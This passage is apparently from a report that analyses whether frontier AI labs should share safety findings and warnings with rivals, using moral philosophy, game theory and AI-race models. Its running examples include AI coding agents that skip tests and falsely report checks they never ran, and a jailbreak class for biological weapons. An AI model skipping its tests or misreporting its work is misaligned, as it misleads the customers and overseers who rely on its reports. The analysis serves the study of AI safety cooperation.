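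Suppose five labs have equal market shares, and their models share a flaw that makes them skip tests when the work goes badly. Customers give a million programming jobs to pairs of agents, with each agent picked at random from the five labs. Each agent writes half of the program and is supposed to test it, and the program fails if either half goes untested. The work goes badly in 2% of jobs, so 20,000 programs fail. The table shows how many fail as more labs fix the flaw.

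| Labs that have fixed the flaw | Failed programs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 19,200 |
| 2 | 16,800 |
| 3 | 12,800 |
| 4 | 7,200 |
| 5 | 0 |

When the finder repairs only its own model, failures fall by 4%, because a program is safe only if both halves come from a repaired model. Of the 7,200 failed programs that contained the finder's work, 6,400 still fail after the repair. As with the two assassins, when both halves are untested, either lab could say that the program would have failed anyway. But if the finder persuades one rival to make the same repair, another 2,400 programs work, and each further repair fixes more programs than the one before.

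The result depends on how customers use the models. If the second agent reviewed the first one's work, and a program failed only when both skipped their checks, the finder's repair alone would prevent 36% of the failures. But 12,800 programs, each the work of two rival models, would still fail.

How much the finder contributed to those remaining failures depends on where the faulty reward came from. If its own researchers invented and published the reward, the finder is in much the same position as a manufacturer that has to recall a part other firms have copied. If every lab took the reward from the same old academic paper, the finder contributed only through competitive pressure that left rivals too hurried to check it, which is much harder to establish. Competition cannot be blamed for every shared flaw, since labs that cooperated perfectly would still copy each other's mistakes.

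### Does each lab answer only for its own model?

A lab might object to warning its rivals about a flaw on the grounds that each lab is responsible for what it decides to release. If a rival knows about the flaw and releases its model anyway, most of the blame for the result does belong to the rival. But a rival that doesn't know about the flaw has not decided to accept it. A warning lets the rival make that decision, so a lab that wants everyone to answer for their own models has a reason to send one.

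The objection also treats responsibility as a fixed quantity, so that the more the rival bears, the less the finder does. Michael Zimmerman rejects this with an example, discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which several people push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle and none of them becomes less responsible because more people join in. Other philosophers would divide responsibility according to what each person contributed. This suits labs better, because they contribute in such different ways, but it still leaves the finder with a share.

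### "It would happen without us"

People who join the AI race often say that it would go on without them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Elon Musk has given this as a reason for taking part. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) considers companies that might mistreat whole-brain emulations, computer copies of human brains, because they think competitors would do so anyway. If every company reasons like this, together they create the competition that each fears.

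Even if Musk is right that dropping out would change nothing, that is a weak argument against sharing warnings, because a single warning can help. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, the philosopher Nefsky (2023) discusses Parfit's case in which 10,000 people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for 10,000 thirsty men. One pint gives each man an extra drop, which he may not notice. Nefsky argues that telling the donors they would be joining a good cause isn't enough, because someone who doubts that the pint helps will also doubt that giving it counts as doing their part. They need a reason to think that it could help. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, argues that Nefsky's own explanation of how it could help fails. Labs don't need to resolve that dispute, because a rival that fixes its model after a warning prevents harm that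 an engineer could count, as in the table. A rival might ignore the warning, but Parfit argues in his draft that each person ought to try when trying requires no sacrifice and there is the slightest chance that enough others will respond.

The objection succeeds against part of the argument. A small lab whose departure nobody would notice puts little pressure on the leaders, so its responsibility has to rest on something else, such as a faulty method it has spread or a product that customers combine with other models.

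### The lab that joined to make the race safer

Anthropic has defended building frontier models by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that it is better to have developers at the frontier who care about safety. Such a lab could say it makes the race safer overall, and so has nothing to make up for.

A lab that says it joined the race to make other people's AI safer may be right about its overall effect, but that doesn't settle what it owes. A volunteer firefighter must still drive carefully to a fire and repair any fence the engine knocks down on the way. If safety is why the lab joined, the findings it can share are among the main benefits that justify its presence. When it withholds one that it could safely pass on, it is left with the same reasons for competing as any other company. So a lab that makes this defence has a stronger duty to share than a rival that admits to being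 in the business for money.

### Must the labs be a group?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes the long dispute over whether a group can be morally responsible. Frontier labs look like an especially bad candidate because they have no shared plan or joint decision procedure. A sceptic could conclude that they don't form a group that can be responsible.

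The argument from contribution places the duty on each lab separately, because each is an organisation that makes decisions and is answerable for what it has done itself. Virginia Held goes further, and thinks that even a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to organise. Suppose three strangers find a man with a bleeding leg trapped in a collapsed building, can't agree what to do first, and do nothing. Held blames the three as a group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that they needed one sensible person to start, and that each is to blame individually. That reply seems right about a single urgent finding, since any lab can call the others. Held's view has more force over the long run. If findings keep failing to reach other labs because nobody has set up a reliable way to send them, no single lab has failed to make a particular call, but all of them have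 tolerated that.

### Leaders and reckless rivals

Young treats the power to influence a process as one reason for greater responsibility, and most philosophers would blame the leaders of a looting mob more than its reluctant followers. Courts have sometimes used a cruder measure. Shrader-Frechette describes a Michigan case in which people injured by the drug diethylstilbestrol could not prove which company had made the doses they took, and the court made every manufacturer liable in proportion to its market share.

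Market share would be a poor measure of how much a lab adds to the danger. The leader often sets the pace, but a lab that is behind may do more harm by cutting corners to catch up, and that sort of release could trigger OpenAI's clause. The leader usually has more money and staff, and it may discover problems in its models before they appear in less capable ones. It therefore has more findings to report and can report them more easily. How far size should affect the sharing of expensive methods is a question of fairness between the labs, but size hardly matters for a simple warning, which even a minor contributor can give.

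If some of the other labs are reckless, the lab that made the finding still has a duty to share it, because their recklessness puts the people at risk in greater danger. But it can make particular efforts pointless. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that if everyone else is certain to bring about a harm whatever one person does, that person need not make futile attempts to cooperate, and the others are at fault. So, as with rescue, a lab may stop warning a rival that never listens.

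The finder would still have to deal with its own part in the danger. In case A, it could program its agents to rerun any test that another company's agent reports having passed, and tell customers why. It could also stop shortening its own testing to match the reckless lab's schedule, because shorter testing puts pressure on the more careful labs to shorten theirs.

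## Free-riding, fair shares and reciprocity

Economists use "free-riding" to mean benefiting from what others contribute without contributing oneself. A lab free-rides if it uses its rivals' warnings to fix its models but never sends any warnings of its own. This is harder to deal with than a lab that ignores warnings, where the effort of sending them is simply wasted. The warnings do make the free-riding lab's users safer, but the other labs are doing safety work for its benefit as well as their own and may eventually stop sharing.

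### Why safety findings resemble a public good

Street lighting is a public good because one person's use leaves no less for others and because it can't be limited to those who have paid for it. Safety findings are partly similar. Any number of labs can apply the same fix without using it up. A lab can keep a finding secret, but once a rival's models are safer, people who contributed nothing also benefit. So do other labs, since a disaster at one would probably bring lost trust and emergency regulation for all.

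Markets tend to produce too little of a good when much of its benefit spills over to people who don't pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that this probably happens with exploratory safety research, because a company pays large fixed costs in advance while others get much of the benefit. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a similar gap within the supply chain, where a company that provides a model to other businesses may spend too little on safety because those businesses don't pay it for the full value they gain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a firm that delays a release for further testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors.

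### A game for three labs

Suppose three labs each make one finding per round and must decide whether to share it. Sharing lowers a lab's payoff by 3, through staff time and lost advantage, and raises the payoff of each of the other two by 2.

| Other labs that share | Payoff from sharing | Payoff from withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |

A lab does better by 3 if it withholds, whatever the others do. If the labs play only once and care only about their own payoffs, all three withhold and get nothing. If all three had shared, each would have received 4 and lost 3 by sharing, for a net gain of 1.

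Repetition can change this. Suppose each lab shares until somebody withholds, after which nobody ever shares again. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a lab gives to the next round relative to the present one. A lab that always shares can expect 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − δ), while a lab that withholds gets 4 now and nothing afterwards. Sharing therefore holds if 1 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 4, or δ ≥ 3/4. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of people playing repeated games with AI systems, gives the general condition for two players as δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P), where T is the payoff from cheating a cooperator, R the payoff when everyone cooperates and P the payoff when nobody does. The payoffs here are 4, 1 and 0, which again gives 3/4.

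For a lab that values future money as highly as present money, δ is the chance that there will be another round. A figure of 3/4 means the lab must expect the game to last about four rounds on average. A lab that thinks the race is nearly over has little reason to protect its reputation for sharing.

The calculation also assumes that the others notice immediately when a lab withholds. If they take *k* rounds to notice, the lab collects 4 in each of them, and the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 3/4. With a delay of four rounds, δ must be about 0.93. Labs can easily hide that they have found anything, so the delay could be long. Even when δ is high enough, sharing is only one possible outcome. *Playing Against the Machine* points out that mutual defection remains an equilibrium, meaning no player can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

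A permanent free-rider may also ruin the arrangement for the other two. If a lab loses 3 by preparing a finding for release, however many labs receive it, two labs that share only with each other each get 2 − 3, a loss of 1. If the loss comes from strengthening competitors, at 1.5 per recipient, the two still gain 0.5 each a round and can carry on without the third. Whether exclusion is a practical threat therefore depends on why labs lose by sharing.

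### What the economics of computer security adds

Economists studied this problem in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to report security breaches to industry bodies called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each spend money to protect a set of data. When one firm shares information, some of its security spending also protects the other. If somebody could enforce sharing at no cost, both firms' total costs would fall. But each firm would spend the same or less on its own security, and in one of the paper's examples the probability of a breach rises slightly, a mild case of risk compensation.

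When the firms can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is that neither shares anything. A firm gains nothing directly by giving information away, and its better-protected partner then spends less on security, so the firm gets back less knowledge it can use. The evidence at the time was thin but consistent with this prediction. In a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite, about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% notified an ISAC.

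Gordon and colleagues proposed a system of payments. The sharing body would charge each firm for the other's actual losses and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if everyone shared fully. Each firm would then want to reduce the total losses, and if all shared fully, the charges and subsidies would cancel out on average. This could work for stolen customer records, but it would be of little use against a catastrophe, which might bankrupt the company that was supposed to pay. They also assumed that neither firm profits when the other suffers a breach, which makes their model more favorable to sharing than the AI market is.

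Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by including customers. In their model, two firms choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, then compete on price. A firm that reports its breaches risks a leak that would frighten its customers, but customers also trust a firm more when they know its competitor is sharing information with it. Under these assumptions, one firm's sharing encourages the other to share and invest more. Firms share more when their products are close substitutes, partly because sharing softens price competition, and larger firms share more than smaller ones. They never share everything, because the risk of leaks becomes too great.

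The frontier labs are large and sell similar products, which would favour sharing. But the result depends on sharing increasing customers' trust. Gal-Or and Ghose found that neither firm would share at all if one firm's sharing reduced demand for the other's product. Customers may well be reassured to hear that labs exchange jailbreaks, but it is less clear that they would be reassured to hear that a lab's model lies about its work and that competitors' models probably do too.

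### Models of AI development

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, treats responsible development as a collective action problem, in which all companies would be better off cooperating but each expects to gain by not doing so. It identifies five conditions that make cooperation more likely: companies trust each other to cooperate, gain a lot if they all cooperate, lose a lot if none does, lose little if they cooperate and others don't, and gain little if others cooperate and they don't.

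In the three-lab game, whether a lab should share depends on both its trust in its rivals and the weight it gives to future payoffs, δ. Suppose a lab thinks there is a probability *p* that both rivals will share for as long as everyone else does, and otherwise that neither will ever share. If δ is 0.9, sharing has the higher expected payoff once *p* exceeds one third. If δ is 0.8, *p* has to exceed three quarters. A lab can also lower the risk by starting with findings it loses little by giving away.

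Askell and colleagues thought that repeated interaction generally makes cooperation easier, but warned that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game played once, because an early leader might gain a permanent advantage. That concern looks more serious in late 2026 than it did in 2019. They also noted that their model is too simple, because companies cooperate to different degrees, may neglect safety unintentionally, and may disagree about whether somebody has broken an agreement.

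Models from 2026 focus on the pace of development. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), every lab starts by devoting half its resources to research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab almost stops its research, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Under one simple assumption about how the danger grows, a racing equilibrium still exists even when safety research moves almost as fast as development can.

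The percentages depend heavily on the chosen inputs, and neither result is about warnings, which a lab can send without slowing down. But the models support the view that labs cannot rely on one conscientious company to solve the whole problem.

### Whether free-riding is unfair

Free-riding can be profitable without being wrong. The usual argument that it is wrong comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who claimed in 1955 that when people restrict their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they are entitled to the same restraint from everyone who benefits. John Rawls developed this into a duty of fair play, which applies when a scheme is just and mutually beneficial, depends on nearly everyone's cooperation, and would let someone benefit without helping. Under this duty, anyone who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme must do their part.

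Robert Nozick objected that people could use this principle to impose obligations on others by giving them things they never asked for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* describes his example, in which neighbours set up a public address system and assign each of the 365 adults a day to run it. After 138 days of music and amusing stories, your turn comes. You have enjoyed some of the broadcasts, but Nozick thinks you surely don't have to give up your day.

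The standard reply is that the neighbours' scheme offers something trivial that people cannot avoid hearing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, George Klosko thinks that a scheme can bind even people who did not choose its benefits, provided that the benefits are worth the effort, anyone can be presumed to want them, and the scheme distributes benefits and burdens fairly. Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, holds that a scheme binds only people who accept its benefits. If a mad doctor kidnaps someone and injects them with a drug that makes them cleverer, they have received a benefit without accepting it. To accept it, they must at least have wanted it, tried to get it or made no attempt to avoid it.

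Both views apply to a member of the Frontier Model Forum that uses the other members' jailbreak repositories but never adds to them, because it joined voluntarily and the repositories are valuable. The member also couldn't excuse itself by saying that the exchange works well enough without its help. Simmons imagines a town that bans evening lawn-watering to preserve water pressure, although half the residents could water without affecting it. A resident who waters anyway still takes unfair advantage of those who obey. The fair-play argument is harder to make against a member that gives too little than against one that gives nothing, because the public descriptions of the Forum's agreement don't specify what each member should contribute.

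The fair-play argument is much weaker against a lab outside the Forum that learns from published papers. Its engineers accept a benefit when they download a paper and use the defence it describes. But a lab that publishes its findings has not set up a joint enterprise with rules, and it can hardly complain that strangers read them. An outsider may still have to share its own findings because of the danger to the public, but it doesn't owe this to the other labs as a matter of fair play.

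### Doing more than a fair share

If one lab never contributes, the others have a legitimate complaint, but what they must do in the meantime is a separate question. *The demands of beneficence* (Murphy, 1993) argues that a principle requiring people to do good should demand no more of each person than it would if everyone complied, even when they expect others to do less. Murphy applied this even to drowning children. If two strangers could each easily save one of two children, and one stranger walks away, the other has to save only one.

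Many people find that conclusion hard to accept. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, agrees with Murphy that the remaining rescuer suffers an injustice, but blames the person who walked away for wronging both the child and the rescuer who has to do extra work. Finley draws on Anja Karnein, who argues that rescuers' duties to people in danger are separate from their duties to each other. On this view, the unfairness does not reduce the duty to save the second child, but it may entitle the rescuer to compensation from the one who left.

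The dispute matters less for warnings than it seems to. If every lab did its part, a lab that found a shared flaw would warn all the others, including any lab that in reality never contributes. That lab's silence does not make the warning more burdensome to send, so sending it is part of the finder's original share. Under Murphy's principle, a lab's obligations do not grow when others fail to comply, but it must still do its original share. The finder is worse off overall without the silent lab's findings, but it would be worse off in this way whether or not it sent the warning.

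Murphy and Karnein do disagree about whether labs must take on work that another lab has neglected. A careless lab might test its models so little that its competitors have to look for the flaws, or might need a repair that it should have developed itself. Murphy would let the competitors refuse. Karnein and Finley would require them to help, although Finley doesn't settle how much and accepts that rescuers need not bear unreasonable burdens.

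Finley gives a real example of why those costs matter. After a boat sank off Lampedusa in 2013, killing more than 300 migrants, Italy began a naval operation credited with saving some 200,000 people in a year. It then asked the rest of the European Union to share the cost. The EU replaced the programme with one that critics accused of putting border control before rescue. Italy's complaint about unfairness didn't excuse anyone for leaving people to drown, but the rescue effort suffered when Italy, which had been doing more than its share, would no longer carry it alone. A lab that funds safety testing for the whole industry could become unwilling to continue for the same reason.

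### Unconditional warnings, methods on terms

A reciprocity condition requires a lab to share only with those who share in return. One proposal would apply it to methods but not to warnings. Every lab whose models might contain a serious flaw would hear about it, but a lab that wanted the technique for fixing it would have to contribute findings, pay or accept other terms.

The main reason for exempting warnings, as with rescue, is that the people in danger have done nothing to lose their claim to help. Patients whose hospital uses a free-rider's model didn't decide that the company should keep its findings secret, and most have never heard of the arrangement. The blog post *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) argues against Murphy that if it is unfair for conscientious people to suffer because of others' moral failings, it is also unfair for the people who need help to suffer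 because of them, and they suffer much more.

Unconditional warnings weaken the incentive to contribute. Finley discusses L. J. Cohen's worry that people will be more tempted to do nothing if they know that others will make up the difference, and has no answer to it as a matter of psychology. The three-lab game shows how strong the effect could be. If a warning alone gives the recipient a tenth of a finding's value, a free-rider that has lost access to methods still gets 0.4 a round from the other two labs, and the discount factor needed to sustain sharing rises from 0.75 to 0.83. If the warning carries a quarter of the value, the free-rider gets 1 a round, exactly what it would gain if everyone shared, so a selfish lab would have no incentive to contribute, however patient it was.

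That is a serious drawback, but withholding warnings is a clumsy way to avoid it. A lab that doesn't know a warning exists may feel the penalty only after its model has hurt someone. If it receives the warning without the method for fixing the flaw, it must pay its own engineers to repair it or buy the repair, which gives it a reason to contribute before anyone is hurt. Labs can add other sanctions, such as higher fees or a published count of each member's reports, without leaving the public exposed.

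The terms for sharing a method should depend on how much the lab loses by giving it away. In case A, where the model lies about its checks, the duty of easy rescue already covers the fix as well as the warning, because the fix is easy to share. Bargaining over it would endanger people for very little gain. Reciprocity makes more sense for a method that took years to develop, such as an elaborate monitoring system that the lab keeps as a trade secret.

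Even then, the finder can't always insist on payment first. As Karnein's argument suggests, the finder ought to hand over the method and claim compensation afterwards if the free-rider has tried and failed to repair the flaw, the expected harm is large, and the finder can bear the loss. Labs could agree on a price or an arbitrator in advance to avoid negotiating during an emergency.

A reciprocity condition is also different from a security condition. In case B, the jailbreak class for biological weapons, a lab may refuse to send a precise warning to a rival that is likely to leak it, even if that rival has shared its own findings generously. A free-rider with excellent security should still receive the warning. Labs that want to exclude a rival, including a foreign one, may be tempted to describe a grievance as a security concern, so it would help if someone outside the dispute checked their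 reasons.

### Labs with little to give

A young lab with 30 employees may use dozens of findings for each one it makes, and may have little to offer that the leaders want. Strict one-for-one exchange would shut it out. In the prompt-injection contest described earlier, attacks transferred more readily from well-defended models to weak ones than the other way round, so the labs with the least to trade can also be those that most need the information.

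Fairness doesn't require equal contributions. Finley imagines one rescuer who can save two children as easily as another can save one, and asks more of the first. Simmons suggests that people should bear burdens in proportion to the benefits they receive. These standards can conflict, because a small lab may benefit a great deal but be able to do little. Ability is the better guide for sharing warnings. A small lab that finds one serious flaw and reports it has done its part, whereas a large lab that finds 100 and reports only ten has not.

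It makes sense for labs to divide the running costs in proportion to how much they benefit. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests stakeholders consider an AI version of the ISACs and explore membership criteria, tiered access and membership fees. Such a body could charge according to revenue and give every member warnings, while reserving expensive methods for those that contribute what they can. A small lab could also contribute work, for instance by testing whether a reported flaw appears in its own models or whether a proposed fix survives a different training process. Negative results would also be useful, because they would show which hazards aren't common to the whole industry.

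These allowances could encourage a company to understate its resources. The sharing body would need to count all of a lab's resources, including money from a rich parent company, and reassess them as the lab grows. Gal-Or and Ghose found that smaller firms have less incentive to share, which is another reason to keep the burden of joining low. A small lab that would otherwise stay out may be the only one to notice a flaw in an unusual kind of model.

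## Whether shared safety work makes an AI race safer

The arguments from rescue, joint responsibility and fairness are based on the harm that a fix would prevent if the rival changed nothing else. But the labs are racing, and a lab that learns how to make its models safer may give up part of that added safety to move faster.

People who favour sharing often think it also calms the race. An article in Lawfare, an online magazine about law and national security, argues that enmity between labs can make a disaster more likely, and that collaboration reduces enmity by giving each lab a stake in the others' standards. Sceptics reply that a shared safety method can simply improve a lab's product, or encourage the lab to build something more dangerous. They also say competitors learn what to aim for from news of a dangerous capability. Economists and political scientists have built formal models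 of several of these claims.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level *c*, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to a maximum μ. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

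Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows anybody's skill, even its own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. Against that, it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. Teams stop trimming when the two sides balance:

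*s* × *e* ÷ μ = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*).

Safety falls as enmity or the number of teams increases. It rises as skill matters more (a higher μ), because a team then gains less by cutting corners on safety.

A team that knows only its own skill takes more risk the weaker it is. When everyone's skill is public, only the top two teams matter. The leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, because that is the highest level at which the runner-up gains nothing by cutting its own safety to overtake. If the two are nearly equal in skill, the leader takes almost no precautions. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ = 1.5.

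| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk: no team knows any skill | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Information raises the danger in every row, which is the paper's best-known result. But frontier labs sell their models and publish test scores, so they can't go back to having no information about each other. Only the last two columns are relevant to them, and the difference between those columns is small and changes direction with the level of enmity. Enmity has a much larger effect on the danger. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce it by sharing technologies or discoveries, though the model doesn't show how much sharing would help.

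The model also has a single prize and a single winner, and only the winner's precautions count. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed these assumptions in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, which models two states racing to build a weapon. They let luck help decide the winner, and found that public information is safer than private information unless a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn that they are close. The race also becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, because safety is then a public good that each side is tempted to leave to the other. Frontier labs are in this situation because their models are all in use at once.

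Knowing what a rival is doing is different from knowing how capable it is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines a race between two firms that can each permanently stop developing a dangerous technology. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster. When the firms only partly trust each other, finding out somewhat faster can make things worse at first, because each waits for the other to stop.

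### When a safer method leads to a riskier system

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each step safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains how Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled it for AI. In their model, a company chooses a point on a curve showing the best performance available at each level of safety. A breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, and the company responds by moving along the curve towards more performance and more risk. Seatbelts and bicycle helmets usually keep most of their benefit despite risk compensation, but competition can cancel the whole benefit of an AI safety method.

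Suppose a lab can build one of three systems. A disaster would destroy the company, so the lab judges each system by its value multiplied by its chance of avoiding a disaster. A rival then shares a method that halves each system's risk of disaster.

| System | Value if no disaster | Risk before | Expected value before | Risk after | Expected value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 90 | 4% | 86.4 | 2% | 88.2 |
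| Advanced | 100 | 10% | 90.0 | 5% | 95.0 |
| Very advanced | 115 | 25% | 86.3 | 12.5% | 100.6 |

Without the safety method, the lab builds the advanced system, which carries a 10% risk. With the method, which halves the risk of any system, the lab does best by building the very advanced system, which would be 2.5 times as risky as the advanced one without the method. The risk to everybody else therefore rises from 10% to 10% × 2.5 × ½ = 12.5%. In general, a method that halves risk makes the public safer only if labs respond by building systems that, without the method, would be less than twice as risky as the ones they would otherwise have built.

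The result holds only if the very advanced system is worth between about 109 and 120. Below that range, the lab stays with the advanced system and the risk falls to 5%. Above it, the lab would have built the very advanced system even without the method, so the method cuts the risk from 25% to 12.5%. The risk also falls to 5% if the method works only on the two less capable systems, or if the lab has a firm rule against releasing anything with a risk above 10%.

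Modeling Cooperation makes the same point about reckless companies. They already push performance as far as they can, so a safety method can do little to make them push further. Somewhat careful companies, however, may push further after a small safety improvement. According to the summary, total risk rises only under restrictive assumptions, including that the improvement works at every level of performance, and this outcome is "highly unlikely" in practice.

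*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about races between states, also found that safety improvements can raise the total risk, but that beyond a certain level of safety every further improvement lowers it. That level is lower when the rivals are more hostile, because bitter rivals are willing to cut corners even without the improvement. So although enmity makes a race more dangerous, it weakens this reason for keeping a safety method secret.

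### What the recent models add

None of the main AI race models from 2025 and 2026 seems to include a lab's choice of whether to share a safety finding with a competitor. The closest is *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which examines what happens when safety research becomes more productive at all three competing labs, much as it would if they shared a good method.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs kept their old pace | Computing power spent on capability research | Risk at the new pace |
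|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Doubled | 32% | 95% | 44% |

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* presents a model in which labs respond to competition by racing faster, which offsets 26% to 34% of the safety gain from sharing. Sharing therefore still makes everyone safer in the model, though the figures are only illustrative.

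*Cooperating against Catastrophe* treats safety knowledge as already shared, since a single safety threshold protects both firms. The faster that threshold rises, the wider the range of conditions in which the firms can sustain a careful pace. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that giving every firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but whether that raises the risk depends on the number of firms. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms. Receiving a method frees the resources a lab would have spent developing it, and there are only a handful of frontier labs, so sharing may make the race safer.

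### Safety methods that also sell

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of a safety method that sped up the industry. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, which were already rivals, published an early version together in 2017, partly to find a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. They used about 900 human judgements to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small language model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. OpenAI used the same approach in ChatGPT, which it released that November, and competitors soon sold chatbots tuned in much the same way.

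Reinforcement learning from human feedback made language models less likely to produce toxic text and more willing to follow instructions. It also made them far easier to sell, which attracted money to the race. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on the method, argued in 2023 that holding it back would have hidden what models could already do, leading to more sudden progress later. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without it, so its net effect on safety remains a matter of judgement.

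Safety work often makes models more capable too. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model using written principles, can improve performance as well as safety. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that safety is an aspect of performance, because nobody wants an unsafe agent. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that researchers who aim only at a safety score may raise it by making the model more capable in general. It recommends looking for work that improves safety more than ordinary progress would.

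The fix in case A, where a model reports checks it never ran, would fail a strict version of that test, because customers will trust an honest agent with longer and more important jobs. But sharing it would mostly help other labs catch up with the finder, without improving the finder's own model. The effect on the race is harder to predict. The finder may hurry to rebuild its lead, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also calculates that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow down. In practice, though, labs publish late and keep some research private.

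### News that something is possible

Case C, the unexpected dangerous capability, raises the different worry that a competitor may respond to the warning by trying to build the same thing. Fear of a rival's progress has driven dangerous research before. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that, had he known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". But withholding research can also alert a rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing nuclear fission research, concluded that it had become secret, and urged Stalin to start a Soviet programme.

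AI has a milder example. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid its raw reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well on many tests. DeepSeek may have been working on the idea already, but o1 had shown that the approach worked.

News that a rival is ahead may also affect how carefully a lab works. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a race game chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round. The participants did not have the lawyers, safety staff or reputations that labs have. Stafford and colleagues predict a similar response among bitter rivals, but only when the trailing competitor is close enough to catch up, because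 one that is far behind gives up.

A warning tempts a rival more when the capability it describes is more valuable. A lab has little commercial reason to want its model to help with biological weapons, so a warning about that will mostly prompt it to test for the problem. Skill at finding software flaws is valuable, so a warning about that also gives rivals a reason to pursue it. A leader could offer rivals something in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the prize is large, the pact works only for some sizes of gap between them.

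### Which layer of a finding speeds the race

The risk compensation argument applies to sharing safer methods, but warning a lab that its model is more dangerous than it thought usually makes the lab more careful. In the three-system example, a lab might wrongly believe its training method is as safe as the improved one. It would then build the very advanced system, expecting a 12.5% risk when the true risk is 25%. A warning that corrected the mistake would lead it to build the advanced system instead, lowering the risk to 10%. Such a warning makes even a lab that cares only about its own survival more careful.

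*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* casts doubt on whether shared safety work makes an AI race safer, because its racers ignore a catastrophe that would hurt them all equally. But a flaw in a lab's own model also brings lawsuits and lost customers that its competitors escape. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. That requires both to know about the risk, and a warning from one firm is one way for the other to find out.

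The result of Armstrong and colleagues applies when the evidence behind a warning reveals how capable the finder's model is. A lab can often reveal less by sending failure rates and the conditions that cause the problem instead of complete transcripts. In case C, the warning itself reveals the capability, so separating it from the evidence helps less.

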